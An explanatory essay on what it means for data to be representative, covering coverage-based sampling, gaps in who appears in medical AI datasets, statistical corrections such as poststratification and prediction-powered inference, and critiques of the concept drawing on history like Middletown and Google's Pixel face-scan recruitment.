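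The mirrored sample had the same proportions as the training data for 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. In the density sample, records farther from their nearest neighbours had a higher chance of selection. The third sample was drawn with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of records that differ from one another. Entropy and distribution distances confirmed that the samples had the intended properties.

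| Training data | Squared error | Gap in predictions | Gap in recognising high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available records | 0.7912 | 0.229 | 0.297 |
| Mirrored sample | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 0.316 |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 0.250 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.7989 | 0.214 | 0.294 |

The squared error was 5 per cent higher with the density sample than with the mirrored sample, and 1 per cent higher with the determinantal sample. These figures are averages over the Californians in the data, 62 per cent of whom are White and 0.9 per cent Native American.

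The gap in predictions is the largest difference, at any income level, between those two groups' distributions of predicted income. The density sample reduced it by about a third, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean smaller errors. If Native American workers earn less, an accurate model will predict lower incomes for them, while a model that predicts the same income for everyone will have no gap. A second measure, which takes people's actual incomes into account, also favoured the density sample, but it too compares distributions of predictions and does not measure how large the errors are.

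The closest result to an error rate by group comes from a simpler task, in which the model only had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Among people who did, the share the model correctly identified differed between White and Native American people by 32 percentage points with the mirrored sample and by 25 with the density sample. Such a gap can narrow because the model identifies more high earners in the small group or fewer in the large one. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report neither the rate nor the squared error for each group. They describe the coverage models as less disparate in accuracy, which fits the narrower gap, but their figures do not show that predictions for Native Americans improved.

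The allocation example cannot explain these results. A linear model with fewer than twenty coefficients has almost no sampling error when fitted to 31,306 records, so the mirrored sample did almost as well as five times as much data. It contained about 280 Native Americans, enough to estimate one coefficient for the group. The coverage samples probably changed which people the model fitted best instead. No straight-line relationship fits everyone, so the fit tends to be closest where most of the records are. The density sample contained more unusual people, so the model fitted them better and typical Californians worse.

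This would also explain the results outside California. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density model had the lower error in 41 of the 50 places, and its error was 4 per cent lower on average across all 50. The mirrored model tended to do better in states whose people resembled Californians. Training on Massachusetts gave the same pattern. The density model did about 3 per cent better on average, but worse in similar states such as Connecticut and New Jersey. Departing from a population's proportions therefore makes a model less accurate for that population, but may make it more accurate elsewhere.

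Neither coverage method used a list of groups to protect. Density sampling reaches a minority only if its members' records are unusual in the traits measured. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite Celis and co-workers, who selected images for visual variety and found that this did not necessarily improve the balance of men and women. Measured by pixels or similar features, pictures of men and women can be much alike.

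### Who is missing

Developers rarely choose their splits as deliberately as these experimenters did. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, examined 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had used American patients to train deep learning algorithms for diagnosis. In 56 of them, they could identify where at least one group of patients came from. Of these studies, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. Texas, the second most populous state, appeared in one study, and 34 states, including Florida, appeared in none. About a fifth of Americans live in California, Massachusetts and New York, but according to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71 per cent of the studies with identifiable locations used patients from at least one of those three states, and about 60 per cent used patients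 from no other state.

The audit found that patients from most states were missing, but it did not show that the algorithms worked poorly for them. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the research "didn't expose bad outcomes", and quotes Altman as saying that researchers still need to learn what effect the imbalance has. He is concerned because where people live is correlated with diet, weather, pollution and much else that affects health. Location may or may not also affect how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, and the answer may differ from one disease to another.

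As a remedy, Kaushal and his co-authors ask that training data "mirror the populations for which algorithms ultimately will be used", in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*. This is also not quite the same as covering every group. A dataset of 10,000 patients that mirrored the United States would include about 17 people from Wyoming. That would be too few to learn from if medicine in Wyoming differed enough to matter, and leaving them out would do no harm if it didn't.

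More recent audits cover countries beyond the United States. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI already in clinical use. Among the studies that gave a location, 29 per cent drew their patients from China, 19 per cent from the United States, 5 per cent from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. Researchers evaluated the models on these patients, who may not resemble those in the training data. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) cites a review of public clinical text datasets, in which none of those with a stated origin came from Africa or Oceania.

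Chen and colleagues also compared the models with clinicians on the same cases. In the country or city where developers had built a model, the models were right 82.9 per cent of the time and the clinicians 77.3 per cent. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1 per cent of the time and the clinicians 76.3 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. The coverage view predicts such a decline in the models' accuracy, but the comparison does not show what caused it. The studies in new places may have concerned harder diseases, and moving a model to another hospital changes the equipment and the mix of illnesses as well as the patients.

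Audits of language and image data show how much judgements of representativity depend on how the term is defined. *AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues 2,447 language datasets that name the countries they represent. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36 per cent of the mentions, which is no more than their combined share of the world's population, about two-fifths. But the datasets do not cover every country. Thirty-nine countries have no dataset at all, and 79 per cent of the possible pairings of a country with a language task have none. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), by contrast, the United States supplies between 14 and 21 per cent of the material with an identifiable country in four of five large collections of captioned images. It has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so it is over-represented relative to its population.

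Auditors often cannot check which groups the training data covers, because developers do not report who is in it. Of the 390 clinical AI studies in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84 per cent did not report ethnic composition and 31 per cent did not report the numbers of men and women. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* found that only six of 118 cancer studies reported race.

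### When more data on a small group does not help

The audits matter for accuracy only if adding the missing people would improve predictions for them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this by changing one group's share of the training data while keeping the total constant. They worked with chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and an artificial set of coloured digits. In each case they first trained a model on a random part of the data and then fine-tuned it (adjusted it on further examples). They did this eleven times for each pair of groups, raising one group's share of the fine-tuning examples from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

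For many groups, the share of fine-tuning data that came from the group did not affect the model's accuracy for it. The chest X-ray model was as accurate for old patients when fine-tuned on none of their images as when fine-tuned only on their images. For other groups, the share mattered a great deal. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

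Increasing a group's share of the training data did not consistently improve the model's performance on it, even when the group was rare in the original data or the model had performed badly on it at first. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20 per cent of the original X-ray data, but performance on them did not improve as their share grew.

Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor in how similarly the model represents people from different groups who have the same diagnosis. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers before making its final decision. If images of sick women and sick men produce similar lists, and images of healthy women and healthy men do too, then whatever the final step learns from one sex should work for the other. In the coloured-digit example, a model that sorted digits into odd and even did equally well on a colour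 missing from the fine-tuning data, since colour doesn't affect the answer. Its accuracy on digits below five fell steeply when they were scarce, since the answer depends on which digit is shown.

They also proved a limit on the effect for a model in which only the final step changes. Let ε be the largest difference between two groups, among cases with the same correct answer, in how often their lists fall into any given region. If two training sets differ only in group proportions, then

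change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. For the red and green digits, the measured distance of roughly 0.08 would allow accuracy to change by 16 or 17 percentage points, but colour had almost no effect. Stronger evidence comes from the real datasets, where groups with more distinct lists were consistently more sensitive to their share of the data. This also held, with larger effects, when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch. In a further experiment, forcing the lists closer together removed the effect, which supports the same conclusion, but the effect was only about one percentage point to begin with.

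For two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race did little to improve accuracy. Balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two to three points. A medical dataset could therefore pass an audit that counts only demographic groups and still lack the variety its model needs.

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, an insensitive group has a σ_g close to zero, so records from any group reduce its error equally well. Alloula and colleagues swapped records between groups without adding any, and when σ_g is zero, an extra record from the small group is still as useful as one from the large group. Their results undercut the claim that balance always helps, but they don't justify leaving a group out. The experiments also used coarse divisions, such as White and non-White, which can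 hide a smaller group whose records do matter.

More data on a group can also fail to help because the group's cases are harder (a large δ_g). Alloula and colleagues cite Claucich and co-workers (2025), who attribute part of the unevenness between groups to differences in difficulty. They also cite experiments on medical images by Weng and co-workers (2023) and Čevora and co-workers (2025), in which accuracy for women stayed level or fell as the share of women rose.

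In other cases the measurements are at fault. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a system for detecting eye disease in diabetics that found 87 per cent of cases in its validation study. In public clinics in northern India it found 60 to 80 per cent, and in some settings it correctly cleared as few as 14 per cent of the people without the disease. It did worse partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures than those used for validation. Adding training pictures of Indian patients taken with better cameras would not have closed that part of the gap, though adding pictures from the clinics' own cameras might have. Wrong labels are a worse problem, because if doctors systematically misdiagnose a group, a model trained on more of that group's records will learn the misdiagnoses more precisely.

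Adding records from an unsuitable source can even make predictions worse. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 photographs of skin lesions from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of them, all showing harmless lesions. Leaving out that study improved predictions for images from the other studies, even though little more than half the data remained. The chance that the model would rank a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one rose from 0.890 to 0.905. One possible explanation is that the large study had skewed the model's estimate of how common harmless lesions were.

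None of these objections applies to test data. A developer who believes that a group needs no training records of its own can check this only by testing the model on enough members of that group. A test set of 1,000 people that mirrors the population contains only ten from a group that makes up 1 per cent of it. If the model's true accuracy for that group is 90 per cent, the standard error of an estimate from ten people is over 9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a serious failure. With 400 people from the group, the standard error is 1.5 points. Anyone who uses the model to compare groups also needs to know its accuracy for each one, because errors that differ between groups can create false differences between them.

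Few manufacturers of medical devices publish enough for an outsider to check this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the public summaries for 95.5 per cent of the devices it covered did not describe the demographics of the patients studied. Reporting may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of 168 devices the US regulator authorised in 2024, 73 came with figures on sex but only 26 with figures on race or ethnicity.

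## The view that unrepresentative data can be corrected

A researcher whose data over-represent some groups can collect better data or correct the result. Many statisticians defend correction. They hold that researchers can support a claim about a population with a representative sample or with a good account of how the people in the data differ from everyone else. In *Big Data needs Big Model*, the statistician Gelman argues that large datasets usually come from whatever source was available, so researchers need a model to generalize from the people recorded to the people they want to describe. He accepts that such a model is risky. But a researcher who reports the plain average of a self-selected sample also relies on a model, which assumes that the people who answered are just like those who didn't.

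### Poststratification

Suppose 40 per cent of a city's adults rent their homes and 60 per cent own them. An online poll about a cap on rents attracts 800 renters and 200 owners. Seventy per cent of these renters and 30 per cent of these owners support the cap, so the plain average is 62 per cent. Poststratification replaces the poll's shares of renters and owners with the city's:

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 per cent

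The researcher generally divides the population into groups called cells, averages the answers within each cell, and weights each average by the cell's known share of the population.

This removes the error caused by the excess of renters, but not any error caused by who answered within each group. Suppose only 20 per cent of the city's owners support the cap, and the owners who answered were unusually sympathetic to it. True support is then 40 per cent, and the corrected estimate is still 6 points too high. Poststratification assumes that within each cell, the people in the data resemble the missing ones on the question asked, which pollsters cannot check from the poll alone. In Meng's terms, the data defect correlation can be large across the whole population but must be close to zero inside every cell.

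### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Smaller cells make the assumption easier to believe. Owners who answer a poll may differ from owners who don't, but among young owners with degrees, the difference is probably smaller. However, dividing a poll of 5,000 people by sex, age, education, race and state leaves many cells empty.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, often shortened to MRP, deals with this by letting cells borrow from one another. A regression estimates how support varies with age, education, state and so on, using everyone in the sample, and predicts support in every cell. Where a cell has respondents of its own, the method moves the prediction towards their average. In a simplified version,

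cell estimate = *w* × cell average + (1 − *w*) × regression prediction, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of respondents in the cell, and *k* is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance of the cells' true averages around the regression's predictions. Suppose *k* is 25, the regression predicts 50 per cent support, and three-quarters of a cell's respondents support the cap. With four respondents the estimate is 53 per cent, and with 400 it is 74 per cent. The researcher then weights the cell estimates by population shares, as before.

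*The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) applied the method to an opt-in survey of Xbox users taken before the 2012 American presidential election. The adjusted estimates were close to those of ordinary telephone polls. To weight the cells, the researchers needed to know who would vote, so they assumed the electorate would have the same makeup as in the 2008 exit polls. If turnout had shifted between groups, the total would have been wrong even with a correct estimate for every cell.

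Gelman's later post *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* explains that the regression helps only by letting researchers adjust for more variables without making the estimates too noisy. Andrew Mercer of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, replied that many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from the Xbox work. That work needed data on party allegiance, which predicts votes very well, and a source for the distribution of party allegiance in the population. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) likewise lists variables strongly related to the outcome as a requirement. Mercer also noted the practical problem that each question needs its own regression, and a typical Pew survey has about 90 questions.

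The margin of error also loses the meaning it has for a random sample. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which discusses the Xbox survey as its authors' own work, acknowledges that the standard errors reported for it "do not have a clear statistical interpretation". Gelman describes standard errors as uncertainty conditional on the model's assumptions, and notes that polls with high non-response have the same problem. He still recommends getting as close to a random sample as possible, because that leaves less for the model to correct.

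### Covariate shift

Machine learning researchers make a similar assumption under the name covariate shift. The mix of inputs differs between the data and the target population, but the chance of each outcome for a given input is the same in both. Researchers can then weight each record with input *x* by

*w*(*x*) = share of *x* in the target population / share of *x* in the data

These are called importance weights. In the city poll, renters get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and owners get 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weighted average is again 46 per cent. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 unevenly weighted answers are as precise as only 500 equally weighted ones.

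The same weights can correct a test score. If a model correctly predicts the views of 90 per cent of renters and 60 per cent of owners, it scores 84 per cent on the poll's respondents but 72 per cent after weighting. Developers can also use the weights in training, so the model fits owners better. When there are too many kinds of input to count, developers can train a second model to distinguish records in the data from records of the target population, and convert its predicted probabilities into weights.

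Like survey weights, importance weights cannot make up for a group with no records. Suppose a tenth of the city's adults live in hostels and none of them answered. Their weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. If support among everyone else is 46 per cent, citywide support could be anywhere from 41 per cent (if no hostel resident wants the cap) to 51 per cent (if they all do). A multilevel regression would still produce a figure for them, based on people of similar age or income, but the data could not show whether it was right. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, guidance endorsed by an international society of drug researchers, therefore recommends checking the overlap between the study group and the target population before calculating any weights.

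### Whether studies of causes need representative samples

Covariate shift requires a stable relation between inputs and outcomes, and causal relations are often more stable than others. Some epidemiologists conclude that a study of causes need not resemble any population, just as immunologists do not look for a representative sample of hamsters. In *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch accepted that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but denied that a scientific study should aim for one.

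In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, Rothman (2014) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. A pollster extends a figure from a sample to the population it came from, while a scientist tries to make a correct statement about how nature works. The scientist does better to study people who are alike, because fewer other causes then affect the comparison. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking and mortality among male British doctors, who differed from most smokers in sex, class and many other ways, and researchers still applied the findings widely. If an effect might vary with age, Rothman recommends spreading participants evenly across ages instead of matching the population. The same reasoning favours including extra records from small groups in a training set.

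The journal invited three comments, which all largely agreed. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, added that representativeness is critical when a study measures how common something is. Nohr and Olsen (2013) observed that after finding a cause, researchers still have to ask how important it is in a particular population, which depends on the other causes present there.

The journal's editors, Ebrahim and Davey Smith, raised the main objection in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* (2013), arguing that self-selection can distort the comparison itself. In a large American study of volunteers, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. The editors suspected that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy in other ways.

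For example, suppose half of all drinkers are otherwise healthy and half are not. Among moderate drinkers, 3 per cent of the healthy and 9 per cent of the unhealthy have a stroke, an average of 6 per cent. Among heavy drinkers, the figures are 4 and 12 per cent, an average of 8 per cent, so heavy drinking raises the risk by a third. Suppose also that moderate drinkers volunteer for a study regardless of health, but healthy heavy drinkers are nine times as likely to volunteer as unhealthy ones. Then 90 per cent of the heavy drinkers in the study will be healthy, and the heavy drinkers' stroke rate will be only 4.8 per cent, so heavy drinking will seem to protect against stroke. A researcher who had measured general health could correct this by comparing heavy and moderate drinkers in similar health. Selection of this kind could hardly produce an effect as large as that of smoking on lung cancer,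 but it could easily produce the 6 per cent increase in cancer deaths that one study linked to processed meat.

Later work on UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers, supports the objection. The organisers invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5 per cent took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for the same ages and areas. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were slightly less likely to. Weights based on ten characteristics removed 87 per cent of the bias in such associations on average, or about 69 per cent when the weights left out the two characteristics being compared. Weighting also reduced the effective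 sample size to 32 per cent of the original.

Most of these associations are descriptive, and Rothman and colleagues could say they were never concerned with description. But weighting also changed a result closer to a causal question. The death rate among people who took no exercise was 34 per cent higher than among the most active before weighting, and 103 per cent higher after it.

Ebrahim and Davey Smith had expected genetic findings to be mostly safe from volunteer bias, since genes seemed unlikely to affect who volunteers. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* found that the bias does affect them. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, a study of the search for genetic variants linked to traits, describes one sign of the problem. In UK Biobank and in the customer data of the testing company 23andMe,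 variants outside the sex chromosomes partly predict a person's sex. No known biological mechanism could cause this, so some variants probably affect participation differently in men and women.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, argue that Rothman's case treats two purposes as one, estimating an effect in a given population and understanding how the effect varies. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in patients under 60 and by 2 points in older ones. A trial with equal numbers of each shows the difference clearly, but its average effect of 6 points is wrong for a region where 80 per cent of patients are older. Weighting the two effects by the region's age mix gives the right figure, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. This is poststratification applied to an effect. Sikorski and colleagues hold that a sample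 used to estimate an effect in a particular population must match that population only on causal structure and on the other causes that could alter the effect. If researchers know how those causes are distributed in the population, the sample need not match on them either.

The debate has since moved in this direction. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a 2026 primer, still calls representativeness "often undesirable" for causal questions. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, asks researchers to state instead how far a finding applies to a named population, and to measure whatever could change it. A study of causes can do without a representative sample, as Rothman rightly argued, but it still needs an account of who took part, because selection can create or hide the association being studied.

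### Prediction-powered inference

The corrections so far deal with people who are missing from the data. Researchers who use a model to label records have a different problem, because they have every record but do not know the true labels. Suppose a model labels 30 per cent of a million reader comments as hostile. For each comment, let *Y* be 1 if it really is hostile and 0 if not, and let *F* be the model's label. Since *Y* = *F* + (*Y* − *F*), averaging over the million comments gives

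true share = average of *F* + average of (*Y* − *F*)

The researcher knows the average prediction exactly, because the model has labelled every comment. The average error is unknown, but the researcher can estimate it without bias from a random sample, like any other population average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this idea.

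The researcher draws 500 comments at random and has people label them carefully. The model labels 31 per cent of the 500 hostile, but the true figure is 27 per cent, so the model overestimates by 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from the model's figure of 30 per cent for the full million gives a corrected estimate of 26 per cent. This is lower than 27 because the model labels a slightly larger share of the sample hostile than of the full million, which suggests that the sample's true share is probably a little high too.

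Combining the two sources gives a more precise estimate than the 500 human labels alone. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 30 of the 500 comments and missed 10 hostile ones. The variance of the errors is then 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.078, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.078/500), or about 1.3 points. The standard error from the human labels alone would be √(0.27 × 0.73/500), or 2 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with human labels alone would take about 1,250 labels.

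A bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the model flagged half the comments at random, the standard error would rise to 3 points, higher than if the researcher had ignored the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions according to how well they match the correct labels, so useless predictions have almost no influence.

The derivation does not depend on how the model was trained, so the training data may come from another country or leave out whole groups. The validation sample, however, must be random. If the 500 comments came from a single football forum, where the model misclassifies ordinary swearing as hostile, the correction of −4 points would not apply to the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A model tuned on the same 500 comments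 would make fewer errors on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

The economists Melissa Dell and Ashesh Rambachan explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* that researchers can give some texts a higher chance of being labelled than others. If hostile comments are rare, researchers can label more of the comments that seem likely to be hostile, then weight the errors to account for the unequal chances of selection, as in a survey. But researchers often label only texts that contain certain keywords, which leaves them with no evidence about the model's errors on the rest. The human labels also have to be accurate, because the method treats them as the truth. According to Dell and Rambachan, a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the model is reasonably accurate.

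Prediction-powered inference therefore still depends on random selection, but of records instead of people. This avoids non-response, because researchers can label a comment without a response from its author. Non-response becomes a problem again when the true answers have to come from people, as when researchers use the method to correct the answers of simulated respondents.

### When no random validation sample exists

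Researchers cannot always draw a random validation sample. Surveyors have to visit villages to check a satellite map of poverty, but researchers often want the map because surveyors cannot reach some villages. Researchers may have true values only from another region or period. Dell and Rambachan set out two assumptions that could justify using those values.

Outcome stability means that a given prediction implies the same chance of poverty in both regions. It is covariate shift with the model's prediction as the input. Measurement stability means that the model has the same error rates in both regions, so it correctly flags the same share of poor villages and wrongly flags the same share of other villages.

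The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose half the villages in a surveyed region are poor. The model flags 80 per cent of the poor villages and 10 per cent of the rest, so 89 per cent of flagged villages and 18 per cent of unflagged ones are poor. In an unsurveyed region, the model flags 24 per cent of villages. Under outcome stability, the share of poor villages there is

0.24 × 89 + 0.76 × 18 ≈ 35 per cent

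If measurement stability holds, the unknown share θ satisfies 0.24 = 0.8θ + 0.1(1 − θ), so θ is 20 per cent. The same data support both answers, and a large survey of the first region would not help to choose between them.

Dell and Rambachan advise researchers to choose between the two stability assumptions by considering how the prediction arises. Measurement stability is plausible when the outcome physically produces the signal, as when burning crops produce smoke that a satellite detects, but a new sensor could undermine it. Outcome stability may be plausible for a score built to forecast poverty from phone records, unless something changes how poverty relates to the score. Existing benchmarks show that models often become less accurate in new places, but they don't identify which of the two relations has changed. According to the checklist at the end of the review, researchers who can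 defend neither assumption should say so.

If no true values exist, researchers can compare several models. When three or more models do better than chance and make independent errors, researchers can work out each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement. For example, if two models each miss 10 per cent of hostile comments independently, both will miss 1 per cent of them. But today's leading models share designs and training text and tend to fail on the same items, so their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how strongly the models' errors are correlated on tasks with known answers. They then report a range instead of a single estimate, and state how much stronger the correlation would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

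## The view that resemblance to the population is not enough

People who hold the first three views want accurate figures and predictions but disagree about how to get them. Some writers object that accuracy is not enough to decide whether a dataset is acceptable. Chasalow and Levy argue that anyone who calls data representative should also explain who chose the traits on which the data match the population, and who benefits from the data. They do not reject representative data or propose a better definition of it.

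They draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who treated resemblance as only one of several kinds of political representation. A parliament with exactly the country's mix of ages and incomes would resemble the voters, but it would not answer to them if they could not remove its members. People in a dataset have even less control, because they usually cannot instruct whoever uses it.

### Who chooses the traits

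No sample can match a population on everything, so someone has to decide which traits matter. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with "The Congress", a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble delegates to represent all of humanity. One delegate could stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the group finds that only the whole world would make a perfect congress.

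Statisticians making an estimate can ignore traits unrelated to the answers, so a pollster can ignore beards but not party allegiance. Chasalow and Levy add that a trait can matter for social or political reasons, whether or not accounting for it improves an estimate.

The Lynds' *Middletown*, a study of Muncie that left out Black residents, shows how an ideal can guide the choice. The historian Sarah Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy cite, concludes that the Lynds' representative community was "less an empirical than a normative proposition", a picture of the white, Protestant America they wished for. The Lynds asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, and two-thirds of the boys in the published table, which excluded Black pupils' responses, answered "true". The Lynds also left out Muncie's Jewish residents, according to Indiana Public Media. Later researchers studied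 both groups, and American RadioWorks' *Middletown Studies Throughout the 20th Century* lists an oral history of the city's Jews and a book about its Black community.

Developers of machine learning systems face the same choice, often without noticing it. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 papers on datasets and benchmarks from a large 2022 conference and found that three explicitly considered which groups to include. If developers don't choose, the largest groups dominate the results. Those who do choose often use categories from censuses or discrimination law, and these categories can work badly outside North America and Europe.

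Bergman and colleagues give the example of a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese. The word "bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means "queue" in Portugal, so a model built on Brazilian posts might flag Portuguese users who complain about waiting in line. A tester who compared error rates only by age and sex could miss this problem, which a comparison by country would probably reveal.

### Counted but not consulted

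In 1862, the *American Agriculturist* worried that speculators were deceiving farmers with false reports about harvests. It asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops. The new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method and worked with its volunteer reporters for years. The reporters were useful because they knew more than most farmers, so nobody expected them to resemble the others.

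By the 1920s, there were problems with the estimates, partly because neighbours misled the reporters. The department then asked farmers to report only on their own farms. This made the reporters' strengths a weakness, because an unusually capable farmer may judge the district's wheat well but have fields that yield more than average. The department eventually adopted random sampling. *Sampling and Democracy* (Didier, 2003) traces this history through the department's archives.

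Random selection ended the long relationships with reporters. By then, the government wanted the figures more for planning its own interventions than for farmers' use. Chasalow and Levy quote a historical account's conclusion that "representativity had replaced participation".

The loss is easy to exaggerate, since most farmers had no say under the old system either, and better estimates could protect them from speculators. But distrust can damage a random sample too. *NASS and U.S. Crop Production Forecasts* describes a decline in farmers' responses to the department's surveys since the early 1990s. NASDA's *Guide to Encouraging Survey Participation* (2026), written for the people who telephone farmers, begins its list of objections with "The government uses this information against us." The decline started decades after the department gave up its old method, so the change of method may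 have had little to do with the decline. Still, if farmers who distrust the government grow different crops or have different yields from other farmers, their refusals will bias the estimates.

### Accurate data and unjust decisions

In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the same premiums as white applicants but offered them only two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers defended this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. Chasalow and Levy find this unsurprising so soon after slavery and amid continuing discrimination. But the insurers claimed that the difference in death rates would last forever, a use of past data that the historian Dan Bouk calls "fatalizing".

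From 1884, activists won laws against the practice in several northern states. They argued that because slavery had ended, the old death rates need not apply to people now buying insurance. A statistician could accept this as an ordinary objection to outdated data and ask for newer figures.

The activists also argued that equal treatment was a right, so even accurate, current death rates could not justify the lower benefit. Chasalow and Levy apply this argument to predictive models, whose users can help bring about the outcomes the models predict. For example, paying a family only two-thirds of the usual benefit after a death leaves it poorer, and poverty shortens lives.

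The argument from rights limits how insurers may use death rates, but it gives no reason to record them less accurately. Anyone who wanted to close the gap in death rates between Black and white Americans would have needed the same figures.

### The authority of the word

George Gallup, who founded one of the first national opinion polls, promoted his surveys in the 1930s and 1940s as a way to restore the "voice of the common man". He stressed that they were scientific and that his interviewers questioned people from every political, economic and age group. But his early polls used quotas, and Igo suggests they undersampled Black people, immigrants, women and people with low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit pollsters' idea of a likely voter. The polls also had close ties to market research, so businesses and political parties may have gained more from them than the common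 man did.

Chasalow and Levy conclude that writers should rarely use "representative" without specifying in what way data are representative, and to what degree. In their example from machine learning, an algorithm picks a small "representative set" from a large collection, say a thousand photographs from a million. If most of the million came from rich countries, a thousand that represent them well will also come mostly from rich countries.

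Even a careful writer cannot control how readers use the word. The Lynds warned that "a typical city, strictly speaking, does not exist", but the public still treated Muncie as representative of the whole country.

### The cost of being included

A developer who finds that a group is missing from a dataset will usually want to collect more data on that group, but the group may not want this. As Bergman and colleagues point out, people who refuse a facial scan will not appear in a facial recognition dataset, so filling the gap means persuading more of them to accept one.

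In 2019, Google was collecting face scans for a feature that unlocks its Pixel 4 phone. Fortune (2019) explained that earlier facial recognition systems had been less accurate for darker skin, partly because their training data contained too few Black faces. Google's contractor, the recruitment firm Randstad, sent workers to find volunteers. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) recounts a New York *Daily News* investigation, which reported that the workers offered $5 gift cards for 3-D scans, had daily quotas and were ordered to prioritize people with dark skin.

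Some workers told the newspaper that managers had directed them to homeless people, who were "the least likely to say anything to the media". Others described passing the scan off as a "selfie game" and pressing people to sign consent forms without reading them, according to reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Many who signed later said they had not known that the form allowed this use of their faces. Google said it wanted the feature to protect "as wide a range of people as possible", in a statement quoted by Android Authority. It suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

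An audit that counted skin tones would have rated the dataset more highly because of these scans. The case shows how a quota can push recruiters towards the people least able to refuse, although Google could have sought the same variety of faces by explaining the scans honestly and paying more.

For some uses, fair recruitment would not be enough. People who expect the police to use a facial recognition system against them may prefer that it recognise them badly. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us". *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how people experience AI-generated images, warns that any data collection can harm some communities.

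Groups can also agree to take part on their own terms. For *Terms of Care* (2026), researchers worked with disability organisations that designed licences for their own image datasets. Each organisation's project lead had the final say on what its dataset contained. Two disability experts had reviewed images generated from 662 prompts and found more defects in those showing people with dwarfism, blind people and people with low vision, which gave the organisations a reason to contribute. Such arrangements are unusual. *Provocation* (2024) cites research showing that many "participatory" AI projects consult people but give them no real ownership or control of the data. A licence also protects a group only if the group can find out who is using the images and enforce the terms.

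### What missing data hide

People who stay out of a dataset can still be affected by decisions made with the model. If the test data leave out a group, both the developers and the group's members may never learn that the model fails for that group. Bergman and colleagues therefore suggest that gaps in test data may be a greater problem than gaps in training data.

They cite a well-known audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial analysis systems on public photographs of members of parliament from several countries, and reported results separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The audit did not require scanning anyone in the street, which suggests that checking a system can intrude on a group's privacy much less than training one. A later study found that the gaps between groups had narrowed in the systems of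 the companies the audit had named.

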